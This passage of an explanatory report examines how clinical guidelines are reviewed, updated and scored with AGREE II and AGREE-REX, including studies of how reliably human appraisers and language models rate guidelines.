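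The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weak for organisations, because a company or specialty society has little to fear from a panel and usually has a public position already. A guideline body could ask organisations to waive confidentiality when they submit comments and let individuals choose. Some projects are more open than the standard requires. *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, a 2026 document on respiratory disease in cattle, lists the groups invited to comment and includes a plan to publish their comments with the authors' replies.

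### Who can comment and who can stop publication

The table compares three bodies. The British entry describes NICE's programme on new medical procedures, such as operations and implants, as it worked when Campbell, Tabiri‐Essuman and colleagues studied it in *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions* (2016).

| | NICE procedures programme | US Preventive Services Task Force | World Health Organization |
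|---|---|---|---|
| Who can comment | Anyone, in any country | Anyone | Mainly invited outside reviewers |
| For how long | Four weeks | Usually four weeks | No standard public period |
| Who answers | A 25-member advisory committee | The task force, in a summary with the final text | The team responsible for the guideline |
| Who has the last word | NICE's executives | Formally the task force, under the health secretary's authority | An internal review committee |

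NICE alerts professional bodies, patient groups and device manufacturers when a consultation opens. Its staff number each comment, remove the author's name and label it by type of author, such as patient or manufacturer, so the committee knows what kind of interest may lie behind a comment but not who wrote it. A member who doesn't specialise in the field leads the committee through the comments one by one. NICE's executives then consider the revised text. Before publication, the people and groups NICE alerted can still challenge factual errors or a failure to follow procedure.

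The World Health Organization relies more on an internal check by its Guidelines Review Committee, which examines the plan for a guideline and later the finished text. WHO does not publish a guideline without the committee's approval, so the committee can stop a badly made one, which public commenters can't do. But the committee belongs to the same organisation as the departments whose work it judges, so it is a poor substitute for outside criticism.

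The US Preventive Services Task Force decides which preventive services most American insurers must cover without charge. A Supreme Court decision in June 2025 affirmed the health secretary's authority over it, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the chair and vice chair, and in September 2026 he named eight new members to the 16-member panel.

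In November 2026 the task force considered recommendations for the first time since March 2025. One was a draft on cervical cancer screening that the previous members had already put out for comment. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), a commentary from AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, cites the *Washington Post* in reporting that some members said health department officials had edited the recommendation and removed references to race and ethnicity. Members asked whether the text could go out for comment again and learned that officials considered the changes editorial, but members disagreed. As AcademyHealth points out, the public can't judge the edits without seeing the original text next to the final version.

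The Institute of Medicine's standards don't cover edits by a government department after external review well. Standard 7.3 requires reasons for changes that respond to reviewers' comments, but the department is not a reviewer. A guideline body could address this by publishing every change between the public draft and the final text, whoever made it.

The task force is also less open about its members than standard 1.1 would suggest. Roger Klein, who directs the agency that supports it, said the agency would post members' non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones, because the disclosure forms are confidential.

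### Whether comments change the advice

Very few researchers have counted what happens to a draft after consultation. The most thorough count, by Campbell and colleagues, covered 183 drafts that NICE put out for a first consultation between December 2009 and December 2014. NICE changed 136 of them (74 percent) afterwards, mostly in background sections such as the description of the procedure. In 70 cases (38 percent), the committee changed something in the recommendations, which could be a detail about consent or training.

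The main recommendation changed much less often. NICE puts each procedure in one of four categories: normal use, use with special arrangements, use only in research, and do not use. The committee reworded the main recommendation in 16 cases and changed its category in only five, or 2.7 percent. Category changes may have been rare because the drafts were sound or because the committee had already made up its mind, and the count doesn't show which.

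Four of the five category changes made the advice more permissive. About 69 percent of respondents were health professionals or their societies and another 9 percent were device companies, so some may have been defending procedures they perform or sell. Five cases are far too few to test this, and there may have been good reasons for every change. Campbell and colleagues could not determine the reasons because the committee had settled the changes in discussion and nobody could reconstruct its reasoning later. A full record of the kind standard 7.3 describes would have shown why the committee made each change.

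The study has other limits. Some of its authors worked for NICE or its committee, and it covered short documents on single procedures, not full clinical guidelines. A count of changes also does not show whether the guidance improved. In 41 consultations, respondents sent studies that NICE then added to its evidence summary, but NICE's own updated search had usually found them too.

Reports on individual guidelines are similarly patchy. *Updated good practice recommendations for outpatient parenteral antimicrobial therapy (OPAT)* describes a four-week consultation that led to nine revisions to recommendations on giving antibiotics by drip outside hospital. In *Sports Pre‐Participation Evaluation in Healthy Adults*, a survey of sports doctors and participants led the panel to modify 11 of 23 draft recommendations. All 23 rested on consensus, which may explain why so many changed, since a panel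 with no trials to cite has less reason to resist a sensible objection. The panel changed four recommendations because of doctors' comments and none because of participants' comments alone.

Many consultations attract few people. NICE received no responses to 24 of its 183 drafts, and the median was three respondents. The American cancer guideline *Systemic Treatment of Patients With Metastatic Breast Cancer* was open for two weeks in April 2023 and drew 13 written comments. *Contextualizing guidelines for the health system of Cyprus* describes consultations that averaged 31 days, in which only 20 percent took part. A statement that a draft "underwent public consultation" therefore means little without the number of responses.

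Comments on a finished draft also arrive too late to change the questions a panel asks. *Protocol*, a 2024 plan for a systematic review of how patients and other affected groups influence guidelines, summarises an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. Two groups proposed questions for a guideline on cognitive impairment. Their proposals were largely similar, but only the group with patient representatives suggested measuring how quickly the impairment progresses.

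### A checklist for reviewers

An open invitation to comment leaves reviewers to decide what to look at. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, offer more direction. Guidelines on traditional Korean medicine each have 12 to 16 outside reviewers, who examine the work from the planning of its questions to the final draft. The researchers collected all 3,630 comments that reviewers had made on 13 guidelines and discarded 1,557 about typing errors, formatting and the like. They condensed the rest into 117 points for future reviewers to check, in four modules:

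- clinical questions (7 items), on the population, treatment, comparison, outcomes and place of care;
- introduction (31 items), on the scope, the disease, and plans for using and updating the guideline;
- methods (39 items), on the panel, the search, the choice of studies, the meta-analysis and the ratings;
- recommendations (40 items), on the wording, the practical details, the evidence summaries, and the certainty and strength given to each recommendation.

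For the invented guideline on leg cramps, a reviewer using the first module would consider whether adults who wake at least twice a week are the right population. A reviewer using the last module would check whether two small trials justify a rating of low certainty. Reviewers write comments and don't give scores. AGREE II, by contrast, has a single item on external review, which covers whether the review took place.

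The Korean reviewers made about 160 substantive comments per guideline, while the median NICE consultation produced 11 comments of any kind. The comparison is rough because NICE's documents are shorter and the Korean reviewers see several stages of the work, but it suggests that a guideline body should assign reviewers if it wants detailed criticism.

The checklist comes from past comments, so it gives little space to problems that reviewers rarely raised. Ten experts approved every item in a single round, but all ten had reviewed such guidelines before, so they may have been endorsing their own habits. Lee and colleagues had not tried the checklist in a real review or counted how many of the original comments led to changes.

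### When to revise a guideline

Under standard 8.2, a guideline body should monitor new research after publication. Standard 8.3 requires an update when new evidence suggests that clinically important recommendations need to change. The Institute gives three examples: a recommended treatment turns out to cause substantial harm, a new treatment proves significantly better, or a recommendation can apply to new groups of patients. If a large trial found that nightly stretching injured tendons, the panel on leg cramps would have to reconvene.

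All three examples depend on new evidence about treatments. The Institute also discusses a 2001 list by Shekelle and colleagues, which also includes changes in the outcomes people consider important, the value they place on those outcomes, and the resources available for health care. The longer list seems better, because a panel might reasonably recommend a drug more widely if its price fell by 90 percent, even without a new trial.

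Shekelle and colleagues applied their list to 17 guidelines from the federal agency that later stopped writing them. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid and one was unclear. They concluded that guideline bodies should reassess guidelines at least every three years. But some fields change faster than others. When another team updated British guidelines on angina and asthma after about three years, it overturned no recommendations and added only one new drug treatment.

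Checking whether a guideline needs an update can take much less work than redoing it. Gartlehner and colleagues compared Shekelle's method, which uses a limited search, with a full new review on six topics in preventive care. The limited search found fewer studies, but members of the US task force judged that none of the missed studies were important to the decision.

Readers of a revised guideline need to know what has changed. Vernooij, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Items for Updated Clinical Guidelines*, developed CheckUp, a 16-item checklist for reporting updates. Five items cover the changes. The new version should be distinguishable from the old one, describe which sections the panel reviewed, label each recommendation as new, modified or unchanged (and note deletions), and justify changes to the scope and recommendations. Four items cover the reason for the update,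 the people who did it, their conflicts of interest and the funder's role. Another five cover methods, from the search for new evidence to external review. The last two cover plans for putting the changes into practice and for the next update.

Vernooij and colleagues tried an early version on ten updated guidelines from 2011 to 2013. Six described their search and four their external review, but fewer than two in ten explained why recommendations had changed. A doctor who had followed the old advice would have had to compare the two versions line by line and guess why it had changed. The sample was small, and reporting may have improved since then.

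### Living guidelines

The Institute cites a heart failure guideline that had 27 recommendations on diagnosis alone. If two of them go out of date, the guideline body can either leave them in place until the next full revision or redo the whole document early. Living guidelines avoid this choice. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) defines them as guidelines whose makers monitor new evidence, continuously or on a schedule, and update only the recommendations it affects.

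Cost is the main obstacle to living guidelines. A conventional guideline takes 18 to 24 months, and screening, synthesising and appraising the evidence by hand takes thousands of hours. A living guideline needs much of that effort at the start, then a search team and a panel that stay available for years and keep their declarations of interest up to date. Figures for the running costs are scarce, so a guideline body can't easily judge which topics are worth the expense. The angina and asthma guidelines would have gained little from continuous updating, but steroids for severe pneumonia seem a good candidate for it.

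External review is harder to fit in. Sending every revised recommendation out for four weeks of comment would slow updates, but skipping comment entirely would let the panel change its advice without outside criticism. A sensible compromise would be to require comment whenever the direction or strength of a recommendation changes, and to publish smaller edits immediately with the old wording beside the new. The dispute over the cervical cancer text shows why a guideline body should set such a rule in advance.

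Automation could reduce the costs. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies from 2001 to 2025 that tested software on some part of guideline development. One search method found 80 percent of the relevant studies. The pneumonia panel based its advice on short courses of antibiotics on four trials, and a search that missed one study in five at random would miss at least one of those four about 59 percent of the time. Another tool was right 88 percent of the time when it selected a study but found only 40 percent of the relevant ones, so it would suit a quick daily alert better than a systematic review.

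Software did better on tasks with clear rules. A program that rated evidence under GRADE was 97 percent accurate on imprecision, which is largely arithmetic, but 73 percent accurate on risk of bias, which takes more judgment. Other programs translated guidelines into formal logic and found contradictory recommendations and dead ends that human reviewers had often missed. One system carried over the logic of unchanged passages to each new version of a guideline, so staff had to recode only what had changed.

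Language models gave mixed results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about 93 percent accurate at sorting 385 statements about how genes affect drug responses. In another study, accuracy was 77 percent overall but only 29 to 40 percent on complex items. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these error rates probably overstate the current problem.

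But newer models don't make up for the lack of practical tests. None of the 47 studies evaluated an automated tool inside a working guideline programme, and none validated a complete system, from the search to the appraisal of the result. There was little evidence on safety or cost-effectiveness. The US Preventive Services Task Force's November meeting led to a new work group on AI in evidence reviews, which would be well placed to run such a test.

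## AGREE II: how a guideline is scored and what the score means

Anyone can check how well a guideline body followed rules like these by scoring its published guideline with AGREE II. According to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review found 40 tools for appraising guidelines, and AGREE II is the one appraisers use most. Another tool, NEATS, measures how closely a guideline follows the Institute of Medicine's standards. Doctors can use AGREE II before adopting a guideline, and guideline bodies can use it on their own drafts.

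Appraisers rate the 23 items below and then make two overall judgments. The AGREE Research Trust, which manages the instrument, has not changed the items since 2010.

| Domain | What the items cover |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope and purpose | 1. Objectives; 2. Health questions; 3. Patients or population covered |
| 2. Stakeholder involvement | 4. Relevant professional groups on the panel; 5. Views and preferences of patients or the public; 6. Intended users |
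| 3. Rigour of development | 7. Systematic search; 8. Criteria for selecting evidence; 9. Strengths and limitations of the evidence; 10. How the panel reached its recommendations; 11. Benefits, side effects and risks; 12. Explicit link from evidence to recommendations; 13. External review; 14. Procedure for updating |
| 4. Clarity of presentation | 15. Specific and unambiguous recommendations; 16. Different options for managing the condition; 17. Key recommendations easy to find |
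| 5. Applicability | 18. Things that help or hinder use; 19. Advice or tools for putting the recommendations into practice; 20. Resources needed; 21. Criteria for monitoring or audit |
| 6. Editorial independence | 22. No influence from the funder's views; 23. Panel members' competing interests recorded and addressed |

### Rating the items

Appraisers first read the whole guideline and look for anything else the guideline body has published about its methods, such as a manual or technical report. They then rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Under the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's manual, an item scores 1 if the guideline has no relevant information or reports it very poorly, and 7 if the reporting is exceptional and meets all the listed criteria. Appraisers also consider whether the information is clear and easy to find, so a guideline may lose points if good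 work is described only in an appendix.

Item 2, for example, has five criteria: the population, intervention, comparison, outcome and health care setting. The invented question about leg cramps meets the first four but doesn't specify whether the advice is for family doctors or sleep clinics. One appraiser might give it a 6 and another a 5. The manual provides no way to decide between them, because the consortium left the scores between 1 and 7 to appraisers' judgment.

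Some items are easier to satisfy than their wording suggests. For item 4, the guideline should give each panel member's name, discipline, institution, location and role. Appraisers also consider whether the members suit the topic and include at least one methodologist, but a panel dominated by one specialty could still score reasonably well. For item 5, a guideline body can earn credit by interviewing patients, inviting their comments on a draft or even reviewing published research on what patients prefer, but it has to report what it learned and how it used the information.

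The scale has no "not applicable" option, so items outside a narrow guideline's scope are hard to score. A guideline on a single drug, for instance, may not cover the other treatments that item 16 is about. Appraisers can give such an item a score of 1 and explain why, or leave it out and adjust the calculation, though the consortium discourages leaving items out. They should choose their approach in advance.

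After rating the 23 items, each appraiser rates the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and decides whether to recommend it for use, choosing "yes", "yes, with modifications" or "no". Appraisers should consider their item ratings when making these two judgments but not calculate the answers from them.

The consortium recommends at least two appraisers per guideline, and preferably four, because more appraisers make the result more reliable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* that each appraiser needs an hour and a half, so a team of four would spend about six hours in total on one guideline.

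### From ratings to a domain score

The appraisers' ratings for each domain become a percentage:

> Domain score = (total of the ratings − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total) × 100

Subtracting the lowest possible total makes the scale start at zero. Without that step, a guideline that received a 1 on every item would still score 14 percent.

In the manual's worked example, four appraisers rate the three items on scope and purpose. The last column shows the score each appraiser would have given alone.

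| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraiser 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 78% |
| Appraiser 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 89% |
| Appraiser 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Appraiser 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 28% |
| All four | 16 | 19 | 18 | 53 | 57% |

The four appraisers' ratings on the three items total 53, out of a possible range of 12 to 84, so the domain score is (53 − 12) / (84 − 12), or 57 percent. With only the first two appraisers, the total would have been 36 on a scale from 6 to 42, for a score of 83 percent. The last two alone would have given 31 percent. Either pair would have met the consortium's minimum of two appraisers. The published score of 57 percent matches no appraiser's opinion, since two thought the guideline described its scope very well and two thought it did so badly.

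A gap that wide may have a simple cause, such as two appraisers overlooking a separate document that sets out the scope. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instructions* allow a team either to use its members' individual scores or to discuss the items and reach a consensus. Discussion would probably reveal the missed document, but a consensus score doesn't show how far apart the appraisers were at first.

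A domain score is the average rating minus 1, divided by 6 and expressed as a percentage. An average of 4 becomes 50 percent, and 57 percent corresponds to an average of about 4.4. Individual ratings affect the score more in domains with fewer items. If one of two appraisers changes a single rating by one point, the domain score moves by about four percentage points for editorial independence but only about one for rigour.

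Good reporting on some items can also make up for a serious omission elsewhere. Suppose a guideline gets a 1 for both its search and its criteria for selecting evidence, and a 7 for the other six items on rigour. It scores 75 percent for rigour, although its panel could have picked whichever studies it liked. In practice, the missing search would probably lower the scores for other items too, such as the strengths and limitations of the evidence. But a reader worried about cherry-picking should check the ratings for items 7 and 8 rather than rely on the domain score.

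### Why the manual has no total and no pass mark

The consortium tells users not to combine the six domain scores, because each measures a different aspect of quality. One guideline might score 90 percent for rigour and 20 percent for editorial independence, and another 55 percent for both. Both average 55 percent, but a reader who suspects that a drug company influenced the advice would treat them very differently. Domain scores are also more informative for most users, according to the AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II FAQ*.

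Averaging the six domain scores would also give some items more weight than others for no good reason. Rigour has eight items and editorial independence has two, so the item on the funder's influence would count four times as much as the item on the search for evidence.

Some researchers average the domain scores anyway. Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues collected 118 publications that used AGREE II. Seventy gave a rating of overall quality, and in ten of those the researchers had apparently calculated it from the mean of the domain scores. Only 38 of the 118 reported both overall judgments.

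Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues then examined which domains influenced the overall judgments. They excluded overall quality ratings that researchers had calculated from the domain scores. In the table, the coefficient for overall quality shows how strongly each domain was associated with the overall quality rating, with the other domains held constant. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a "yes" rather than a "no" on recommending the guideline changed when the domain score rose by ten percentage points. An odds ratio of 3, for example, would turn odds of 2 to 1 into 6 to 1, while an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

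| Domain | Coefficient for overall quality | Odds ratio for "yes" against "no" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 0.175 | 1.14 (0.95 to 1.37) |
| Stakeholder involvement | 0.062 | 1.14 (0.93 to 1.38) |
| Rigour of development | 0.300 | 2.96 (2.40 to 3.72) |
| Clarity of presentation | 0.203 | 1.58 (1.30 to 1.93) |
| Applicability | 0.163 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
| Editorial independence | 0.065 | 1.03 (0.91 to 1.17) |

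Rigour mattered most for both judgments, which seems right for an instrument that assesses method. Surprisingly, when the other domains were equal, appraisers recommended guidelines with poor disclosure of funding and conflicts about as readily as those with good disclosure. An appraiser's recommendation is therefore weak evidence of editorial independence, and readers concerned about conflicts of interest would need to check that domain, the sixth, separately.

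Appraisers usually agreed on whether to recommend a guideline, at least in their published answers. For 708 of the 797 guidelines with a recommendation, the team gave a single answer. For 17, members of the same team gave all three possible answers.

The consortium also sets no minimum score for a good guideline, because the importance of each domain depends on the user. A hospital about to change its routines needs good advice on putting the recommendations into practice, but a researcher checking only whether the panel searched the literature properly can ignore that domain. The trust added guidance on interpreting scores to the manual in 2017 but still sets no fixed cut-offs.

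Users set their own thresholds, and their choice can greatly change how many guidelines count as high quality. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, scored 227 rehabilitation guidelines. They classed a guideline as high quality if it scored at least 60 percent in every domain except applicability. Thirty-two guidelines (14 percent) qualified, compared with 68 (30 percent) at a threshold of 50 percent.

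*An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines for Managing Problems*, on problems associated with cannabis use, used a threshold of 65 percent. The researchers chose it because guidelines approved by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council typically score above it. A threshold based on real guidelines is easier to defend than a round number, although it assumes the approved guidelines are good enough to be a benchmark. Neither threshold allows for uncertainty in the scores. The guideline in the manual's example would fail both thresholds if all four appraisers' scores were counted, but pass both if only the first two were.

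### Whether appraisers agree

Researchers often measure agreement between appraisers with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between guidelines rather than from the appraisers. A value of 1 means the appraisers agree exactly. A value near 0 means the scores are almost no help in telling which guidelines are better. The value can fall below 0 when appraisers agree less than they would by chance.

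The consortium tested AGREE II in two studies before releasing it. In *Development of the AGREE II, part 1* (2010), participants rated a guideline on the new seven-point scale, which replaced a four-point one, and answered questions related to adopting it. Their ratings predicted those answers well. The consortium also hoped to find a shorter version for busy users, but the results gave no basis for choosing which items to drop. According to the cannabis study, agreement between raters in the development research ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across the domains when four people scored each guideline. Internal consistency, which measures how closely the items within a domain correlate, ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

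For the other development study, the consortium wrote good and bad guideline excerpts for 21 of the 23 items and gave 30 participants a mix of the two. They rated the good excerpts higher in every case. This shows that people can recognise what the manual describes as good reporting, at least when the contrast is deliberate. Real guidelines are often in between, and the test can't show whether good reporting leads to better care.

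Mao and colleagues' experience suggests that appraisers may need more than the manual to score guidelines reliably. Before the formal scoring, their four appraisers trained with the manual and its tutorial, scored some guidelines as a pilot, and discussed the results with methodologists.

| Stage | Agreement, lowest to highest domain |
|---|---|
| First round, after training | −0.09 to 0.66 |
| After a consensus meeting | 0.43 to 0.81 |
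| With a structured workbook | 0.84 to 0.93 |
| Final round, after an updated search | 0.84 to 0.92 |

Clarity of presentation had the lowest figure in the first round, so trained appraisers disagreed most about whether recommendations were clear and easy to find. This might seem one of the simplest things to judge.

The workbook groups the scale's seven points into three levels (high, low and very low) and gives examples for each item. An appraiser who is unsure whether a vague description of a search deserves a 3 or a 5 can compare it with the examples. The workbook probably explains much of the improvement in agreement, but not all of it. Agreement had already risen after the consensus meeting, and by the third round the appraisers had scored the guidelines before and discussed their differences. Mao and colleagues had no comparison group that rescored the guidelines without the workbook.

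Mao and colleagues also calculated agreement in an unusual way, converting the ratings to a weighted scale and penalising some disagreements more than others, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the development research. A shared workbook can also increase agreement without making the scores more accurate. If its examples are too lenient about conflicts of interest, for instance, all four appraisers will be too lenient.

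Still, the jump is large enough to affect how to read published AGREE II scores. The trust doesn't require appraisers to reach any particular level of agreement, and mentions only that a team can calculate it. A score from two people who report neither their level of agreement nor any scoring rules they added to the manual's deserves much less confidence than one from a team that reports both.

### What the rehabilitation guidelines scored

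The 227 guidelines scored highest on scope and purpose and on clarity of presentation, averaging 73 percent for each, and lowest on applicability (practical help with using the guideline), at 36 percent. They averaged 52 percent for stakeholder involvement, 49 percent for rigour and 47 percent for editorial independence. Individual scores varied widely, from 0 to 100 percent for editorial independence.

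The low score for applicability is a particular problem in rehabilitation. A doctor can prescribe a drug from a name and a dose, but a therapist who reads "offer exercise" needs to know what kind, how hard, how often and for how long, and what equipment to buy. Mao and colleagues cite reviews of guidelines in other fields that found the same weakness. The 163 guidelines in English scored 39 percent for applicability, and the 64 in Chinese scored 28 percent. Guidelines from 2021 onwards scored higher than older ones in every domain except applicability.

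Mao and colleagues also looked for features that high-quality guidelines shared, and the most striking was external review. Of the 106 guidelines that reported one, 30 were high quality, compared with only two of the other 121. After adjusting for how the panels had reached their recommendations, the odds ratio was 20.39, with a 95 percent interval from 4.66 to 89.27. The interval is so wide because only two high-quality guidelines reported no external review. A method better suited to such small numbers gave an odds ratio of 16.24.

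The finding is partly circular, because external review is itself item 13 of AGREE II, so it doesn't establish that guideline bodies can greatly improve their guidelines by sending drafts to outside reviewers. A guideline that moves from a 1 to a 7 on that item gains 12.5 percentage points for rigour, even if nothing else changes. To reach the 60 percent threshold, a guideline needs an average of about 4.3 on the other seven items if it scores 7 for external review, and about 5.1 if it scores 1.

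That advantage matters because the average guideline scored 49 percent for rigour, not far below the threshold. It probably can't account for the whole difference, since a guideline also had to pass four other domains. Much of the rest may come from the kind of organisation that arranges external review, since one with the money and staff to recruit reviewers can also afford a proper search. The same circularity affects other features of the high-quality guidelines, because AGREE II has items on both the search for evidence and the updating procedure. All 32 reported using systematic reviews, and 22 had a set time for updating.

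Researchers could remove the circularity by recalculating the rigour score without item 13 and testing the association again. To find out whether review improves guidelines, they would also need to compare drafts with final versions, as the study of NICE's consultations did.

### Whether a high score means good advice

The most serious criticism of AGREE II is that appraisers can give a guideline excellent scores without knowing whether its recommendations are right. Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of a Tool to Assess the Quality*, describe a study by Nuckols and colleagues of five guidelines on disorders of muscles, bones and joints. The guidelines scored well, including more than 80 percent for rigour. But the study's participants found that they left out common clinical situations and contained recommendations of uncertain validity. (Nuckols and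 colleagues published in 2008, so they presumably used the first version of AGREE.)

The two conflicting guidelines on steroids for severe pneumonia show why this is hard to fix. An appraiser could reasonably give both high scores for rigour, although a doctor can't follow both. To choose between them, the appraiser would have to judge whether the evidence deserved a moderate or a low rating, which requires knowing the trials as well as the guidelines.

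The consortium has never presented AGREE II as a test of medical correctness. Defenders can also argue that outsiders can check a guideline's process. A hospital manager can find out in an afternoon whether a panel searched systematically, but would have to repeat the review to check its conclusions. A low score for rigour is a good reason to doubt that a guideline rests on the evidence, as it claims. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as a reason to adopt every recommendation.

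Brouwers, who also led the consortium, and her colleagues responded with a companion instrument called AGREE-REX (Recommendations Excellence). It assesses whether recommendations are credible and usable, with nine items in three groups:

- clinical applicability: the evidence, and how relevant the advice is to its users and to patients;
- values: what matters to users, patients, policy makers and the panel itself;
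- implementability: whether the recommendations fit the guideline's purpose, and how other places could adopt them.

An AGREE II appraiser checks whether the guideline body sought patients' views. An AGREE-REX appraiser also checks whether the outcomes in the guideline matter to patients and whether their preferences influenced the advice. For the leg cramp guideline, the AGREE-REX appraiser would look for evidence that people with cramps care more about unbroken sleep than about the number of cramps, and for a recommendation that reflects this.

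To test an 11-item draft of AGREE-REX, 322 volunteers scored 161 guidelines, two per guideline. Two trained staff scored the same guidelines with AGREE II. The AGREE-REX scores correlated only weakly with the AGREE II domains, from 0.10 for clarity of presentation to 0.43 for applicability, with 0.27 for rigour. If the draft measured the quality of recommendations as intended, the quality of the process did not predict it well.

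AGREE-REX scores correlated much more closely with the volunteers' overall ratings of how usable (0.81) and how clinically credible (0.76) the recommendations were. Brouwers and colleagues treat this as evidence for the instrument, but the same person gave the AGREE-REX score and the overall ratings after reading the same guideline. Someone who liked a guideline would tend to rate it highly on all of them. The AGREE II scores came from different people, which would make their correlations with AGREE-REX scores lower.

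Reliability was also modest, at 0.47 for the average of two appraisers and 0.69 for five. Brouwers and colleagues calculated these figures with a standard formula, under which the reliability of an average rises with the number of appraisers:

> Reliability of k appraisers = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one appraiser

A reliability of 0.47 for two appraisers implies about 0.31 for one. If a doctor working alone scored a guideline with AGREE-REX, the score would therefore depend more on the doctor than on the guideline. The final version has fewer items and simpler scales, which may improve reliability, but the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the test.

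AGREE-REX only partly closes the gap. Its evidence item covers whether the panel considered bias, inconsistency, indirectness and imprecision, so an appraiser who has read only the guideline could still miss that the panel misread its trials. The instrument is most useful for finding well-documented recommendations that are of little use to the people who have to follow them.

AGREE II is also due for replacement. According to the AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE III* (2025), an international consortium began developing a new version in September 2025 with money from Canada's national health research funder. *It's time for an update*, an editorial by Akl, Bennett and colleagues (2025), sets out the consortium's plans to take account of living guidelines, fairness between groups of patients, wider involvement of the people affected, and the use of AI in making guidelines. The present items fit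 living guidelines poorly. If a panel updates one recommendation every few months, a score for the whole document may be out of date almost as soon as appraisers finish it.

*Assessing the trustworthiness of health guidelines recommendations* (Arienti, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for TRUSTGUIDES, a separate group of tools that would score single recommendations. They would cover the certainty of the evidence, the strength of the recommendation, conflicts of interest and whether the advice is current, among other things. The researchers will choose items through Delphi surveys and compare the results with AGREE II. Scoring recommendations separately makes sense because one guideline can contain both a recommendation based on several large trials and another based on a panel's hunch. But it would take far more work, since many guidelines have more than 20 recommendations.

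Appraisers can use AGREE II on clinical advice that didn't come from a standard guideline process, though the trust warns that such documents tend to score poorly, especially for rigour. The consortium didn't design AGREE II for guidance on how to organise health care, let alone for codes of practice on AI.

### Language models as appraisers

Scoring one guideline takes six hours of expert time, which is a lot for a hospital choosing between ten, so researchers have tried using language models. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 28 guidelines on measuring drug levels in patients' blood. It scored each guideline four times, taking about three minutes per guideline. The researchers then compared its scores with human appraisers' published scores.

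Overall agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.753, but the model's scores were on average 12.5 percentage points higher than people's. The difference was largest for stakeholder involvement, at 22.3 points, and almost zero for clarity of presentation. For individual domains, the model's score was usually between 31 points below and 56 points above the human score. Wang and colleagues counted a difference of up to 33 points as acceptable, and 81.5 percent of the scores met that test. But a guideline that falls well short of a 60 percent threshold could pass it easily if its score were 33 points higher.

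Altammami and colleagues report a larger bias in a second comparison, where the language model's scores exceeded people's by 22 to 60 percentage points, depending on the domain. The model gave guidelines credit for steps whose details were missing. If a guideline mentioned a "systematic search", for instance, a lenient appraiser might assume that the panel had searched several databases and recorded its search terms, but under the manual a guideline earns points only for what it reports. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the model gave higher scores than people did mainly to the better guidelines, while people gave higher scores than the model did to the weaker ones.

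Mao and colleagues tested whether their workbook, which had helped people, would also help two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, rate 221 of the rehabilitation guidelines. Each model could look up the relevant scoring criteria before rating an item and had to give a written reason for each rating. The figures below show how closely the models' ratings agreed with those of two human experts, whose agreement with each other was 0.752.

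| | AGREE II criteria only | With the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.613 | 0.709 |
| o1-mini | 0.629 | 0.687 |

The workbook brought both models' ratings closer to the experts', but they did not match them. The models still sometimes cited sections that didn't support their ratings, read too much into ambiguous text, or missed information because of where it appeared in a long document. A person checking the ratings would therefore need to read the guideline as well as the model's explanation.

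Mao and colleagues also tried the method on six guidelines for repairing a torn knee ligament, for which another team had already published scores. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the published scores was 0.711, between those of two human experts (0.734 and 0.651). It took about five and a half minutes per guideline, while the experts averaged 15 and seven minutes. Six guidelines are too few to show that the model is as good as an expert. Both experts also worked many times faster than the usual hour and a half. An appraiser who spends seven minutes on a guideline is unlikely to have read all of it, so that expert is a weak standard for judging the software.

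All these AGREE II comparisons used models from 2024 or early 2025, well behind the best available in late 2026. Somewhat newer models have been tested in similar ways on other instruments, and not all of them scored too high. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026) compared three models with people on a tool for scoring studies of medical teaching. GPT-5 gave slightly lower scores than people did, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher ones. Gemini scored the weaker studies too high and the stronger ones too low. Subtracting 12.5 points from every score would therefore work for some models and make the scores from others less accurate.

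*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (2026) covers a task closer to rating evidence. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, exactly matched the human consensus on the risk of bias in 64.5 percent of judgments, while two human reviewers matched each other in 81.2 percent. Most of the model's differences from the consensus were small, such as "low" instead of "probably low". Counting such small differences as matches raised agreement to 91.4 percent for the model and 97.5 percent for the reviewers.

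For now, a language model seems most useful for finding the passages relevant to each item, with a person giving the rating. Appraisers could also have the model quote the sentence that justifies each point and give a 1 wherever it finds nothing to quote. This would address the model's tendency to give credit for details missing from the guideline, and a person could check each quotation in seconds.

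## How far guidelines meet the standards, and who checks

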